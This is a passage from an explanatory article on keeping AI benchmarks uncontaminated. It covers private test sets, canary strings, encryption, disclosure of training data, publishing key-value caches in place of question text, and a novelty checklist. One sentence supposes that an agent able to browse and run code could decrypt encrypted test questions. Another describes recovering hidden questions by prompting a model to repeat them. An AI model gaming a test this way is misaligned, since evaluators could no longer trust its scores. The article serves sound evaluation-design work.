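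| Disclosure of training data | No, but it shows whether they are new | No, but it shows whether it is new | Developers reveal trade secrets |

Keeping a test set private does not make its contents new. EnigmaEval, which is unrelated to Enigmata, collects puzzles from existing contests. Scale AI originally kept its 1,184 puzzles and their solutions private to protect the benchmark. Scale Labs later mentioned an open-source version with 1,161 puzzles and explained that the puzzles came from online archives. Models may already have trained on these puzzles, even though privacy could hide which ones were in the test.

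Al-Lawati and colleagues add that private testing limits how often people can run a benchmark, and that companies are reluctant to hand over a model's weights. Testing over the internet doesn't require the weights, but it exposes the questions.

Fresh questions make results harder to compare over time, since a lower score may only mean that the new round was harder. Designers can reduce this problem by retesting a few older models in each round. New problem families are also expensive. For ARC-AGI-3, the human testers' basic pay was between $56,000 and $68,000, on top of the cost of designing the games.

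Marking a file usually means adding a long random string, called a canary. Developers can exclude every document that contains it from training data, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete it. Neither method works if someone copies a question without the string. Encryption stops a crawler from collecting readable questions, but an agent that can browse and run code may be able to decrypt them if the key is posted nearby.

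Of the defences in the table, only disclosure could let outsiders find out whether a model has practised a family. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning. This tests for reused or paraphrased problems, but to support a claim about families, a developer would also have to list the kinds of task and the generators it used.

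### Publishing questions that models can't train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues argue for a more radical defence: publishing questions in a form that models can answer but can't be trained on. When a transformer processes a question, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. It needs only these and one more set of numbers, from its second-to-last layer, to start answering, whereas ordinary training needs the tokens themselves. A designer could therefore run the questions through one widely used model, then publish the stored numbers and the correct answers without the text.

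Other models represent text differently, so evaluators would have to translate the numbers for each one. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite earlier research that connected parts of separately trained networks with little loss of performance, but they haven't shown that the complete system works. Storage is manageable, since compression could reduce the data for 100,000 tokens from 50 gigabytes to about 350 megabytes. The proposal doesn't suit tests in which a model's actions affect what it sees next, such as ARC-AGI-3.

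A more basic problem is that people may be able to recover the text. Researchers have already reconstructed inputs from stored keys and values, though Al-Lawati and colleagues report that this is much harder with many newer designs. If the original model can use the numbers to answer a question, a simpler attack may be to add an instruction to repeat the question instead. Even if the text stayed secret, the proposal would protect only the items, because developers could still generate similar ones from a description of the benchmark.

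### A release checklist

A claim of novelty should be narrow enough to stay true as new models appear. For a test with random grammars, a developer might write: "We generated these 200 grammars on 5 December 2026, after the release of every model in our results. The grammars are new to those models, but the task and the standard ways of solving it are not."

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from practice tasks, recommends stating what the training and test tasks share and what changes between them. If they share the whole procedure, an improvement may only reflect reuse of a template, and if they share nothing, a lack of improvement is uninformative. The same advice applies to a benchmark's public examples and private questions.

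Before release, a designer should record:

1. The date when the questions were final, and the date of release.
2. The exact models that the claim covers, with their release dates and known training cut-offs.
3. What is new (the instances, notation, rules or solution method) and what is familiar.
4. Where and when the designer searched for similar tasks, including public puzzle generators.
5. Who has received the questions, including companies whose models were tested over the internet.
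6. Whether models could search the web or run code during the test.
7. When new questions or families will replace the current ones, and which older models will take the test again.
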